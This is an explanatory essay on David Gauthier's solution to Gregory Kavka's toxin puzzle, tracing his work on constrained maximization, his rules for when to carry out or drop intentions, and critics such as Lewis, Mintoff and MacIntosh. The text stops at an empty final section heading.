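# David Gauthier on the toxin puzzle: why it is rational to intend to drink and then to drink

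## What is the toxin puzzle, and what had Gauthier already said about keeping commitments?

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment about intention and rational choice that the American philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. Someone offers you a fortune for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, and the money depends on the intention alone. Most philosophers hold that drinking would be irrational, since by then it can gain you nothing. Many infer that a rational person who sees this in advance cannot form the intention or win the money. David Gauthier (1932–2023), a Canadian philosopher best known for trying to ground morality in rational self-interest, held that a rational person can form the intention and should then drink. His answer developed from some twenty years of work on agreements and threats, and it is hard to follow without knowing some of that work.

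### Kavka's case

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day, but it wouldn't endanger your life or have lasting effects. He offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you have every reason to trust will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m., hours before the time for drinking, and you are then free to change your mind.

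Your first thought, to take the million and not drink the toxin, fails because someone who is thinking that way at midnight does not intend to drink. Planning to intend tonight and change your mind in the morning fails for the same reason, since with that plan you at most intend to intend to drink.

Intending to drink would be easy if you had a separate reason to drink, but the billionaire's contract forbids you to arrange one. You may not, for example, promise someone who would never release you that you will drink, sign a contract that gives all your assets to your least favourite political party if the vial is still full tomorrow evening, or hire a hitman to kill you in that event. The billionaire also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or arranging to forget the relevant facts. A promise to yourself would help only if you were one of the rare people who never let themselves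 off. You also can't persuade yourself that drinking brings the money, because you are the first person to receive the offer (or, in Kavka's variant, because past winners drank less often than past losers). You end up gritting your teeth and muttering "I will drink that toxin" as midnight approaches.

The argument underneath the story has five steps:

1. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking cannot change which.
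2. Drinking will make you ill for a day. So when the time comes you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.
3. You know all this tonight.
4. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, meaning features or consequences of the act that you value.
5. So you cannot intend tonight to drink tomorrow.

Kavka hedges the conclusion slightly, saying that you cannot do it "or have extreme difficulty doing so", and he leaves the end of the story open. Gauthier disputes step 2.

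Kavka draws two lessons. The first is that intentions, like beliefs, are only partly under the control of the will. Your reasons for acting constrain what you can intend, much as evidence constrains what you can believe. If intentions were inner performances or commands to oneself, you could just issue the command at midnight. The second lesson is that reasons to intend can differ from reasons to act. The million dollars gives you a strong reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink. People ordinarily judge an intention both by its results and by whether the intended act makes sense, and here the two standards conflict. Kavka thinks you must therefore give up rational action, rational intention, or some other part of your rationality, such as your correct belief that you need not drink to be paid.

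### Autonomous effects and nuclear deterrence

Most intentions matter only because they lead to acts. If I intend to go to the dentist, the intention benefits me only through my going, so my reasons for intending to go are my reasons for going. But an intention can also have effects that occur whether or not the act follows, which Kavka (1978) called autonomous effects in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. The million dollars is one such effect. It gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, because you keep the money whether or not you drink. If an autonomous effect is large enough, it can be well worth intending to do something that you would be better off not doing.

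Kavka first met the problem in nuclear strategy. His example was a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, since a bluff would probably be discovered. Retaliation after an attack would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Yet the intention would very likely prevent the attack. Kavka concluded that it would be right to form the intention, but that an agent could not form it while remaining both rational and moral. Such an agent could only start some process, such as a programme of re-education, in the hope of becoming someone willing to retaliate.

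He thought the problem arises because an intention is both the end of the act of forming it and the beginning of the intended act, and we can assess it as part of either.

The toxin puzzle, which grew out of a conversation with the philosopher Tyler Burge about the 1978 paper, removes two complications found in deterrence. A deterrent intention is conditional, and if it works, the occasion for acting on it never comes. The intention to drink is unconditional, so a person who forms it wakes up rich and still has to decide whether to drink. The reason against acting on the intention is also now a day's sickness instead of the deaths of millions, which leaves a question about the person's own interests.

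### Constrained maximization

Gauthier came to such cases from his work on the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of an agreement that each side would gain by breaking. Suppose you and another person each choose, once and independently, whether to keep an agreement. The table lists your payoff first.

| | The other keeps | The other breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You break** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

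Whatever the other person does, you gain a point by breaking. If you both reason this way, you each get 1 point when you could have had 2.

On the orthodox view, an act is rational only if, at the time of acting, the agent expects it to have the best consequences for her aims. Gauthier calls someone who always chooses this way a straightforward maximizer. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted her with the constrained maximizer, who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others of the same disposition even when breaking one would serve her aims better. As Mintoff explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), the constrained maximizer estimates how likely the other person is to cooperate, works out what she can expect if she cooperates too, and compares that with what she would get if nobody cooperated. If she is 80 per cent sure of the other person, keeping the agreement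 has an expected value of 1.6. She keeps it because this is more than the 1 she would get if nobody cooperated, even though breaking it has an expected value of 2.6. If she is only 40 per cent sure, keeping it has an expected value of 0.8, so she breaks it. Gauthier's later work again uses the comparison with no cooperation rather than with cheating.

A self-interested person can do better by being a constrained maximizer. Assume first that everyone's disposition is transparent, meaning that others can see it without error. Nobody will then cooperate with a straightforward maximizer, so she gets 1. A constrained maximizer gets 2 when she meets another constrained maximizer and 1 otherwise. If the chance of such a meeting is *p*, she expects 1 + *p*, which is more than 1 whenever there are other constrained maximizers to meet.

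Real people are not transparent, so Gauthier replaced that assumption with a weaker one, translucency, which holds that others can detect a person's real dispositions better than chance, though not infallibly. How accurate detection must be for constraint to be rational depends on the payoffs and the make-up of the population. Suppose the payoffs are those in the table above and half the population is constrained. Two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time, a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise neither cooperates. Constrained maximizers then average 1.35 and straightforward ones 1.1. If recognition falls to 50 per cent and deception rises to 30 per cent, the averages are 1.1 and 1.3, so constrained maximizers do worse. In this population, the two types do equally well when recognition is three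 times as frequent as deception. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, recognition has to be eleven times as frequent.

Critics have still found gaps in the argument. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the model by adding accidental exploitation and examining the limits on the translucency values. He still judged it defective, because it arguably fits only a lone rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff notes that two people who will each cooperate only if they expect the other to do so may both wait forever. These problems are serious for a theory of agreements, but they matter less in the toxin puzzle. The only other party is the billionaire, and Kavka stipulates that the scanner makes your intention transparent, which is the assumption Gauthier's critics were least willing to grant.

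It does not help him with the next step, which is to show that if being a constrained maximizer is rational, then so is keeping an agreement when breaking it would be more advantageous. In chapter 6 of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier says that this does follow. He allows that imperfect agents may have reason to dispose themselves to make bad choices, but holds that if a perfect agent's dispositions are rational, then "surely her choices are also rational". In *Rational Agent, Rational Action*, Darwall (1986) describes Gauthier as moving from the claim that constrained maximization is the theory it is rational to accept to the claim that it is the correct theory of rational conduct.

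That "surely" has drawn much criticism. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) asks what the disposition is. If it is a fixed mechanism that makes a person cooperate against her preferences, then her cooperation is neither fully voluntary nor rational, even if she was glad to acquire the mechanism. If it is a new preference for cooperating with similar people, then she is doing what she most prefers, and nothing constrains her. MacIntosh thinks the second reading is the better philosophy, though Gauthier would have to give up some of his other claims to accept it.

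### The 1984 rule and Lewis's objection

For a fuller defence of the step, *Morals by Agreement* refers readers to Gauthier's paper on nuclear threats, "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). There he defended the rule that an agent should carry out an intention if it was rational to form it on what was then known. Gauthier restates the rule in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the paper in which he gave it up. Before making a threat, the agent weighs the gain from success against the loss from failure, each multiplied by its probability. If the balance favours the threat, she makes it sincerely. If the threat fails, she reviews the calculation and carries out the threat if the calculation was sound on the information she had. She may reconsider if her circumstances turn out quite different from those she envisaged, or if she finds that she never had good reason to form the intention.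 The threat's failure alone is not grounds for reconsidering, because she allowed for it at the start.

*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs Gauthier's 1984 argument as follows. Forming the intention to retaliate best serves the agent's aims, so it is rational. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so the rationality of the intention makes retaliating rational too. Kavka also believed that a rational agent cannot intend what she sees to be irrational, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He held that retaliating is plainly irrational, so a rational agent cannot intend it.

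Gauthier's paper had imagined an objector who holds that it can be rational to adopt an intention on which it would be irrational to act. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) said he was that objector. Gauthier had said that such a person actually agreed with him but put the point paradoxically, and that it is inconsistent to accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Lewis denied both charges. He held that the agent should form the intention to retaliate but should not retaliate. He saw no contradiction in this, because forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, to be judged separately. Unfortunately, the act she should perform may cause the one she should not. Dworkin (1985), who took Gauthier's side on this point in *Nuclear Intentions*, identified the same disagreement. Kavka and Lewis treat whether to make a threat and whether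 to carry it out as logically independent questions, whereas Gauthier thinks a rational threat needs no second justification when the time comes to carry it out.

Gauthier replied, in a passage Mintoff quotes, that he could not understand the position. He asked how someone who knows now that retaliating would be irrational can form the intention to do it. Mintoff answers that an agent can if she is willing to expose herself to influences that will make her irrational in the right respect. That seems correct for nuclear deterrence. But the billionaire's contract forbids hypnosis and similar methods, so Lewis's advice is much harder to follow in the toxin case.

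Lewis had seen the difficulty himself, and he cites Kavka's toxin paper in a footnote on it. To implant an intention, you must implant something that would move you to act, presumably a desire. Acting would then satisfy a desire you have, which seems to make the act rational. Lewis replies that the act is rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire does not fit with the rest of what you want.

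Lewis did not dispute the rationality of the intention itself. Mark Vorobej, whose objection MacIntosh reports, accepted for the sake of argument that acts inherit their rationality from dispositions, but asked which disposition counts. The best disposition to have is retaliatory before an attack and peaceable after it. If the rationality of an act depends on the disposition that is best when the agent acts, then even on Gauthier's own terms she should not retaliate once attacked.

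### Why the toxin case is harder for Gauthier

In the prisoner's dilemma, if you break the agreement while the other person keeps it, you get 3 and they get 0 instead of 2. Breaking an agreement also hurts the other person in an example Gauthier liked to use, adapted from David Hume. A farmer helps with my harvest because I have sincerely assured him that I will help with his. Once my crops are in, I am about to retire to Florida, I will never see him again and I have no particular feeling for him. Gauthier thinks I should still help, and he insists that this is a matter of rationality, not morality. Many readers will agree that I should help, but it is hard to be sure how much of that agreement comes from Gauthier's reasoning and how much from the thought of the farmer, who has given up days of work and would harvest alone without my help.

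Kavka's story has no counterpart to the neighbour. The billionaire gains nothing if you drink, and he has told you in advance that you may change your mind. You have promised him nothing, and the money was payment for intending at midnight to drink, which you really did. If you then don't drink, no one is worse off and you avoid a day of pain.

Strictly, constrained maximization does not apply to the toxin puzzle. It concerns joint strategies, and on Darwall's account of the theory, a person who is not in a prisoner's dilemma should maximize her own utility, which here means not drinking. To get the opposite answer, Gauthier needs a more general principle, on which reasons for forming an intention are also reasons for acting on it, even when no one else is involved. The 1984 rule was such a principle. Given what you knew at midnight, forming the intention was worth a million dollars minus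 a day's illness, and by the afternoon you have learned nothing that changes that calculation. But the rule depends on the link between intention and act that Lewis rejected, and the toxin case has no injured neighbour to make that link look plausible.

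## Why does Gauthier think it rational to drink?

The 1984 rule rested on the assumption that if an intention is rational, so is acting on it, which Lewis denied. In "Assure and Threaten", Gauthier starts with a more basic question: what is deliberation for? He supposes that your aim is for your life to go as well as possible (the aim need not be selfish), and he agrees with his opponents that your reasons for acting depend on that aim. But they think the dependence is direct, which leads them to the orthodox view. Gauthier thinks this is a mistake, and his argument begins with the harvest example.

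### The two farmers

Gauthier describes a farmer who is about to retire to Florida. The farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each does better harvesting together than alone, but the neighbour will help only if he expects the farmer's help in return. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer is a poor liar, so the farmer needs to give him a sincere assurance. In a later variant of the story, Gauthier assigns numbers to the farmer's outcomes: 5 if he harvests alone, 8 if they help each other and all goes well, and 10 if he takes his neighbour's help and gives none.

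If you hold the orthodox view, you already believe that you will have sufficient reason not to help your neighbour once your crops are in, because you will then lose 2 points by helping and gain nothing. If you also believe that you act on your reasons, you can't sincerely assure him that you will help. So he stays at home and you get 5 points.

You can't plan to get 10 by giving a sincere assurance and then defaulting, because if you already plan to default when you give the assurance, it isn't sincere. Gauthier agrees that you might give a sincere assurance and later change your mind, perhaps even with good reason if your circumstances or values have changed. But because you can't choose this as a plan, he leaves it out and compares only the courses of action that you can choose as wholes. The best of these is to give the assurance and keep it, which is worth 8. Gauthier thinks you have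 reason to help when the time comes because helping is part of the best course of action you can choose.

An opponent could accept that this is a reason but think that saving 2 points is a better one. Gauthier answers that if you agreed, you would know it when you gave the assurance, and you would end up harvesting alone. The opponent could also say that the whole course matters most before the harvest and the saving matters most afterwards. But you would foresee that change too, which would be enough to make the assurance insincere.

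Alternatively, the opponent could accept the result and say that 5 is perhaps the best a rational person can do here, and that she shouldn't be criticised because good liars, or people who are fond of their neighbours, do better. Gauthier replies that being rational doesn't limit what you can do in the way your capacities or character might. You are able to help with the second harvest, and would if you had sufficient reason. So if acting on your reasons leaves you with less than you could have had, he suspects that you have the wrong account of your reasons.

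Gauthier has to add the qualification that whether one act is rational can affect whether another is possible. A person who thinks she is rational, and that keeping an assurance would be irrational, can't sincerely give it. In the harvest case, you lose 3 points by harvesting alone only because of what you believe it will be rational to do after your own crops are in.

### From acts to ways of deliberating

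Gauthier's opponent can still say that you should make yourself irrational. On this view, helping really is irrational, but it is rational to convince yourself that it isn't. Once you have the false belief, you can give the assurance and get 8. The opponent admits that it would be even better to recover the true belief just after your own harvest, but you can't arrange for that in advance. Gauthier says that this opponent might be Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who later replied to him.

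Gauthier thinks the position owes its appeal to an analogy with belief. The standard for a belief is truth, and whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how you came to hold it. A belief is rational if good methods of inquiry support it, though good methods sometimes lead to error. But your life may go better if you hold a belief that good methods don't support, as when a patient recovers faster because she overrates her chances. It can then be rational to acquire an irrational belief. The objector treats action the same way, with what Gauthier calls success in place of truth. An act is successful if, when you do it, it is part of a life that goes as well as possible for you. On this view, good deliberation is whatever tends to find successful acts, and your life may sometimes go better if you deliberate badly.

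Gauthier sees no reason to think that individual acts have a standard of this kind. You care about how your life goes, so the obvious thing to assess is the overall effect of deliberating in one way and not another. That effect has two parts. A way of deliberating leads you to do certain acts, but it also makes other acts possible or impossible, as it does when you try to give your neighbour an assurance. This gives him the following argument:

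1. A way of deliberating is rational if and only if using it does the most to make your life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible.
2. An act is rational if and only if a rational way of deliberating supports it.
3. If you always choose the act with the best consequences from then on, you can't give sincere assurances that would benefit you. If you are willing to keep such assurances, you can.
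4. So the willingness to keep them is part of the rational way of deliberating, and keeping them is rational, even when you know that breaking them would then be better for you.

The objector can accept step 2, so the dispute is about step 1. Gauthier argues that there is another account on which rational deliberation doesn't defeat its own purpose, and that it would be a mistake to settle for a self-defeating account when this one is available. He doesn't think the objector's position is inconsistent. His argument gives a reason to prefer his theory but doesn't prove it, and someone who sees nothing wrong with a self-defeating account of rationality need not accept the theory.

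In a footnote, Gauthier observes that the "irrational" way of deliberating which the objector ought to recommend is the one he defends as rational. Both want you to become a person who helps, but they disagree about whether such a person makes a mistake in helping. The disagreement is substantive, because the objector's farmer gets her 8 only while she fails to see that her belief is false, whereas Gauthier's farmer can understand her situation completely and still give the assurance.

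Andreou (2016), in *Figuring Out How to Proceed with Evaluation After Figuring Out What Matters*, doubts the contrast between judging acts directly and judging them through ways of deliberating. Andreou holds that even the most direct evaluation of an intentional act involves evaluating different ways of deliberating about what to do. If so, Gauthier's opponents also judge ways of deliberating, and they disagree with him about which effects of those ways of deliberating should count.

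### The toxin

Gauthier changes some details of Kavka's toxin puzzle, including the times. In his version, a wealthy scholar who studies how people choose pays you at midnight if he then believes that you sincerely intend to drink the toxin at eight the next morning. As in Kavka's story, the payment comes before the drinking.

More importantly, Gauthier replaces the brain scanner with a donor who is famously good at reading people's intentions. This makes the case more like the harvest, where the outcome depends on whether the neighbour believes you. A good enough liar could also win the money, which she couldn't do in Kavka's version, though Gauthier says you have little hope of fooling the donor. Gauthier also leaves out Kavka's ban on outside help.

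Suppose that the money is worth 100 to you and that the illness costs 1.

| Course | Result | Can you plan it at midnight? |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then drink | 99 | Yes, if you think drinking will be rational |
| Form no intention and don't drink | 0 | Yes |
| Intend to drink, then refuse | 100 | No, though it could happen if you changed your mind |

At eight o'clock, with the money in the bank, someone who holds the orthodox view would refuse to drink, because drinking would leave her with 99 and refusing would leave her with 100. But if she knows at midnight that she will reason this way, she can't form the intention to drink, so she gets 0. Gauthier's agent considers in the morning only acts that fit the commitment she made the night before, so she drinks and gets 99. No way of deliberating that she could knowingly adopt at midnight would get her 100. So by the argument from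 the harvest, her way of deliberating is the rational one, and drinking the toxin, the act it selects, is rational too. Gauthier adds the proviso that keeping the commitment must leave her better off than if she had made none, which it does, since she gets 99 rather than 0.

Gauthier rejects Kavka's claim that you will have no reason to drink. Usually you have a reason to intend to do something because you have a reason to do it. Gauthier thinks the toxin case reverses this order, so that you have a reason to drink because you had a reason to form the intention. He knows that some people will think it mad to drink, but he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

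The philosopher Howard Sobel found it mysterious that forming an intention could make an act rational "just like that". But one of his own examples seems to support Gauthier. Someone offers you a nickel, payable now, if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes, and he doesn't care whether you actually hand it over. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, thinks that a rational agent could clearly earn the nickel. Since a rational agent doesn't intend to do irrational things, handing over the pencil must have become rational, even though the only consideration beforehand was the slight bother of doing it. The toxin puzzle has the same structure, but handing over a pencil is so little trouble that most people would do it for no particular reason. It is much less obvious that they could intend to drink something that would make them ill for a day.

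### Tied to a couch

Gauthier has another argument for people who think it mad to drink. Imagine that just before midnight you could have yourself tied to a couch, with a tube running from the vial of toxin into your mouth. One timer releases the toxin at eight, and another later unlocks your bonds. If the donor accepted this as evidence of your intention, and you had no more pleasant method, you would surely do it. If the uncomfortable night takes away a further point, you end up with 98. Gauthier says it must then be rational just to decide to drink, since that spares you the night on the couch and leaves you with 99.

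The couch example shows that the illness is no objection to the plan as a whole, since almost anyone would accept it, and a bad night as well, for a million dollars, but it doesn't show that drinking is rational. If you use the couch, you make your only decision before midnight, while it can still affect whether you get the money, and you decide nothing at eight o'clock. In the toxin puzzle you have a second decision to make after the money has arrived, and the dispute is about whether that decision is rational. Gauthier anticipates the objection that it is rational to make up your mind to drink, if you can, but still irrational to drink. He answers that on this view a rational person has to outwit her own rationality. That answer relies on the argument about ways of deliberating, so the couch example adds no independent support.

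It is also doubtful that being tied to a couch counts as intending anything. Mintoff discusses Sobel's similar suggestion that a person might bind herself by sheer willpower, as if mentally handcuffing herself to the stove so that she can't answer the door. Mintoff objects that being unable to do otherwise is not the same as having an intention. You can reconsider an intention, and you work out how to carry it out, whereas someone handcuffed to a stove may be struggling to get free. Mintoff says such methods produce "non-actions". Gauthier seems aware of the difficulty, since he stipulates that the donor must not treat the bonds as a way to avoid having any intention at all. In any case, Kavka's contract would presumably forbid using the couch.

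Alfred Mele invented a case that more clearly separates the intention to drink from the rationality of drinking. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, describes Mele's character Ted, who is under a curse that makes him drink any vial of toxin he comes across. He can control only whether he drinks it intentionally, and his intentions persist unless he finds a sufficient reason to revoke them. Ted can form the intention and win the money, because he is going to drink the toxin anyway and so has no reason to change his mind. But nothing about drinking makes it worth doing. If Mele is right, knowing that you will drink can make the intention possible without making the drinking rational, as Gauthier's objector would say about the couch.

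### "Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle"

Gauthier returned to the subject in "Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle" (1998), a chapter in a volume of essays for Kavka. According to Rudy-Hiller, he accepts Kavka's link between intentions and reasons for acting in this chapter, but thinks you will have a reason to drink because drinking is part of the best course of action available to you. This assumes, as in 1994, that you could not adopt a course of action in which you intend to drink and then refuse.

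Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, cites the chapter for Gauthier's further view that at midnight you must believe both that you will have some reason to drink and that in the morning you will still think this reason should prevail.

The chapter's most important addition is about whether you could adopt that belief because it would benefit you. Suppose you reason at midnight, "If I believed that I had sufficient reason to drink, I could form the intention, and I would end up with 99. So I should believe it." In a passage that Levy quotes, Gauthier says that this won't lead you to adopt the belief. To believe something is to believe that it is true, and the benefits of believing it are "quite irrelevant to determining whether the belief is true". By contrast, he finds it at least plausible that if you would benefit from forming an intention, even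 allowing for the disadvantages of carrying it out, then you have reason to form it and, if things turn out as you expected, to carry it out. He finds the corresponding claim about beliefs implausible.

It follows that to win the money you must think Gauthier's theory is correct, and can't just talk yourself into it because believing it would benefit you. In Levy's reconstruction of the argument, which combines several of Gauthier's papers, you must intend to drink in order to follow the best course. To intend to drink, you must believe that you will, and you will believe that only if you believe that drinking is in your interest. So it is in your interest to hold this last belief until the time comes to drink. All of this could be true even if drinking is not in your interest. Levy therefore adds the premise that you are rational and reached the belief by rational reflection, while noting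 the objection that even rational reflection doesn't guarantee truth.

The point also bears on the inference Darwall found in *Morals by Agreement*, from a theory's being rational to accept to its being correct. By 1998 Gauthier denies that the benefits of believing you have a reason to drink can show that you have one. His 1994 argument avoids that mistake because it judges ways of deliberating, not beliefs, by their benefits. But it still needs step 1, the claim that benefits are the right standard for ways of deliberating, and he can't defend that claim by pointing out that people who believe it end up richer.

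### McClennen's resolute choice

The view closest to Gauthier's is Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). McClennen distinguishes three ways of planning. A myopic planner considers only what she prefers now. A sophisticated planner also predicts what she will prefer later, and rejects any plan she would not then want to carry out. A resolute planner adopts the best plan and carries it out because she has adopted it. Faced with the toxin, a sophisticated planner foresees that she won't want to drink and gives up, unless she can find something like the couch. As Levy reports, Gauthier prefers resolute planning because it gets the same benefits without the drawbacks of binding yourself. With the numbers above, the resolute planner gets 99, while the sophisticated planner gets 98 on the couch, or 0 if the donor forbids it.

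Rudy-Hiller names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters from the common view that an ordinary rational person can't form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to. Mele (1996) also groups the two together, criticising their responses in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

Gauthier rejects the idea that a resolute agent owes it to her past self to carry out a decision. In a 1997 paper on resolute choice, which Levy quotes, he writes that giving weight to concerns she no longer has "would make no sense" to a rational agent. The toxin drinker does not need to do this, because at eight o'clock she still wants to have the money and not to be ill, just as she did at midnight.

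## When may an intention be dropped, and why does the toxin differ from a failed threat?

An agent who carried out every intention she formed would often act foolishly. Gauthier therefore needs a rule that separates the intentions she should carry out from those she may drop, and it must place the intention to drink the toxin among those she should carry out. In "Assure and Threaten", he rejects two simpler rules before arriving at his own.

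### Foolish promises and generous offers

All three rules rely on an idea that Gauthier calls intentional compatibility. A later act is intentionally compatible with your earlier acts if you could have performed the earlier ones intentionally while consciously intending the later one. Suppose you buy a ticket to Boston because you mean to fly there. You wouldn't have bought it if you had intended to stay at home, but you could have, so staying at home is compatible with having bought it. But breaking a sincere assurance is incompatible with having given it, and refusing the toxin is incompatible with having intended at midnight to drink it.

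The simplest rule, to choose the best act compatible with everything you have done before, would settle the toxin puzzle but is too strict. Suppose you sincerely promise to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an interview that matters greatly to your future. The meeting hardly matters, and your absence would only slightly inconvenience the other person. Gauthier thinks it is clearly rational to break the promise, but the rule forbids this because breaking the promise is incompatible with having made it.

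One could repair the rule by requiring compatibility only with earlier acts that were themselves rational, which would let you break the foolish promise, but Gauthier objects to this repair. Suppose you offer $100 for an object when you should have known that its owner would happily take $50. She hands it over and can neither make you pay nor damage your reputation. Since it was irrational to offer so much, the repaired rule lets you keep the object and pay nothing. Gauthier sets aside the obvious moral complaint. He argues that a seller would be foolish to deal with you if she knew you would pay only if you still thought your offer was the best you could have made, so you would go without something you wanted.

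The promise and the offer differ in how you would have fared with no commitment at all. You would have done better to promise nothing. But you would not have done better to make no offer, because the object is worth $100 to you, even though a lower offer would have been better still. So Gauthier asks the agent to compare two things when the time comes to act:

1. how well she expects her life to go if she does the best act compatible with her commitment;
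2. how well she would have expected it to go if she had made neither that commitment nor any alternative to it.

If keeping the commitment leaves her at least as well off, she keeps it. If it leaves her worse off, the commitment has proved foolish, and she does whatever is best from then on. That may still be what she promised, for example if breaking her word would hurt her reputation enough to leave her worse off than keeping it.

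Mintoff illustrates this 1994 test with an everyday case. Someone going away for ten weeks offers you thirty dollars now to mow his lawn while he is gone. Once you have the money, mowing takes effort and brings you nothing more. Under the test, you should still mow if having the money and doing the mowing leaves you better off than if you had never agreed.

The comparison leaves out the tempting option of taking the thirty dollars and leaving the grass uncut. Gauthier thinks you can't make the commitment while keeping that option under review. If at midnight you plan to reconsider in the morning, and to refuse the toxin if that then seems best, you don't sincerely intend to drink it, even if you are confident that refusing won't seem best.

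### When the money doesn't come

Drinking the toxin easily passes the test because it leaves you with 99 instead of 0. The 100 you could get by refusing is not part of the comparison.

Gauthier doesn't discuss what you should do if you sincerely form the intention and the money never arrives, but we can apply his rules to that case. His donor, unlike Kavka's scanner, could make a mistake. Suppose the donor recognises a sincere intention nine times in ten. If you intend to drink whether or not he pays, your expected result is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × (−1) = 89, so the intention looks well worth forming. You form it, but the donor misjudges you and the money hasn't arrived by eight o'clock. Under the 1984 rule, you should still drink, because your calculation was sound and allowed for this outcome. The 1994 test gives the much more believable answer that you should not drink, because drinking would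 leave you at −1 and you would have had 0 without the intention.

An anonymous referee gave Gauthier a harder case, in which a commitment brings the expected benefit but also causes unexpected harm. Suppose the donor pays you, but thieves read about your prize and steal it, along with savings worth another 50. If you drink, you end up at −51, whereas without the commitment you would have had 0, so by the 1994 test you need not drink. Yet you got what you formed the intention to get, and it is odd that a burglary should release you from drinking. Gauthier thought he could handle such cases by considering policies as well as single commitments, but he left the details for later.

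### The neglected lane

Gauthier designed the 1984 rule partly for threats, but the 1994 test gives a very different result for them. In his example, again about farmers, you and your neighbour both use a lane to the public road, and his farm lies a short way beyond yours. You have always maintained the shared stretch together. Now he proposes to stop helping, because you need the lane yourself and will presumably maintain it without him. You threaten to let it go unmaintained if he stops. You would most like to share the work, but would rather do it all than have no maintenance. Your neighbour would most like you to do it all, but would rather share the work than have no maintenance.

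Suppose you make the threat sincerely and he stops anyway. If you carry it out, nobody maintains the lane. You would prefer to maintain the lane alone, as you would be doing if you had never made the threat. So carrying out the threat fails the test.

Nearly every failed threat will fail in this way, because a threat, as Gauthier defines it, commits you to something you expect to be worse for you than putting up with what you are trying to prevent. If you preferred an unmaintained lane to doing all the work, you would just be telling your neighbour your plans. The exceptions are cases in which, when you made the threat, you misjudged how bad either outcome would be for you. A rational person can see this beforehand, so it seems she can't sincerely threaten at all.

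The toxin differs from a failed threat because you already have the money when it is time to drink. An assurance that works also brings you a benefit before you have to do your part, so you can weigh that benefit against the burden of doing it. You have to decide whether to carry out a threat only after it has failed, when it has brought you nothing and carrying it out would make matters worse.

### The risky harvest and the retraction

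Gauthier says he wouldn't be altogether unhappy to find that threats are irrational, even though he had defended nuclear deterrence more than once. But the test also excludes some assurances that look sensible. In another version of the harvest story, you get 5 and your neighbour gets 9 if each of you harvests alone. If you help each other, he gets 10, while you have an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0. If he helps you and you don't help him, you get 10 and he gets 0. Before you have to help, you will know whether helping would leave you with 8 or 0.

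Your expected result from mutual help is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which beats 5. But if you are unlucky, helping will leave you with 0, and by the 1994 test you should break your word. You can therefore sincerely offer only to help if your luck is good. That offer is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to your neighbour, who can get 9 by himself, so he stays at home. You get 5 instead of an expected 6.4, and he gets 9 instead of a certain 10.

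The 1984 rule would solve this problem, since you would honour the assurance whatever your luck. The two rules compare as follows.

| Situation when you must act | If you keep the commitment | If you had made none | 1984 rule | 1994 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, money paid | 99 | 0 | Keep | Keep |
| Toxin, money not paid | −1 | 0 | Keep | Drop |
| Risky harvest, good luck | 8 | 5 | Keep | Keep |
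| Risky harvest, bad luck | 0 | 5 | Keep | Drop |
| Failed lane threat | No maintenance | You maintain it alone | Keep | Drop |

Gauthier declines to return to the 1984 rule. He now thinks that a threat's failure gives the agent a reason to reconsider, because she learns something from it. She knew that the threat might fail but believed that making it was her best course, and she has since learned that it wasn't. If she carries it out anyway, she disregards that knowledge. In the original harvest story, the farmer learns nothing of the kind when his neighbour comes to help, because his assurance has had exactly the effect he wanted.

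MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, points out that a risky assurance has the structure of a threat. Suppose someone will make it 80 per cent likely that he cooperates first if you make it certain that you will cooperate second. If he then defects, you still have to cooperate, and you end up worse off than if you had never committed yourself.

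Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, finds the same difficulty with risky assurances and asks whether it would disappear if a chance of benefit were itself a benefit. On that thesis, the unlucky farmer gained a four-in-five chance of a good result from his assurance. But he would have to give weight to that chance even though he knows the good result did not occur. A failed threat also gave its maker a chance of success, so it is hard to see how the thesis could justify keeping risky assurances without also justifying carrying out failed threats.

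Risk also creates a problem in the toxin puzzle. If the donor sometimes makes mistakes, and he pays only people who intend to drink whether or not the money comes, a person who follows the 1994 test can't form that intention, because she knows she wouldn't drink if he failed to pay. So she gets 0, when her expected result could have been 89. Kavka's reliable scanner removes the problem, so his original version is easier for Gauthier to handle than Gauthier's own.

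### Policies and apocalyptic threats

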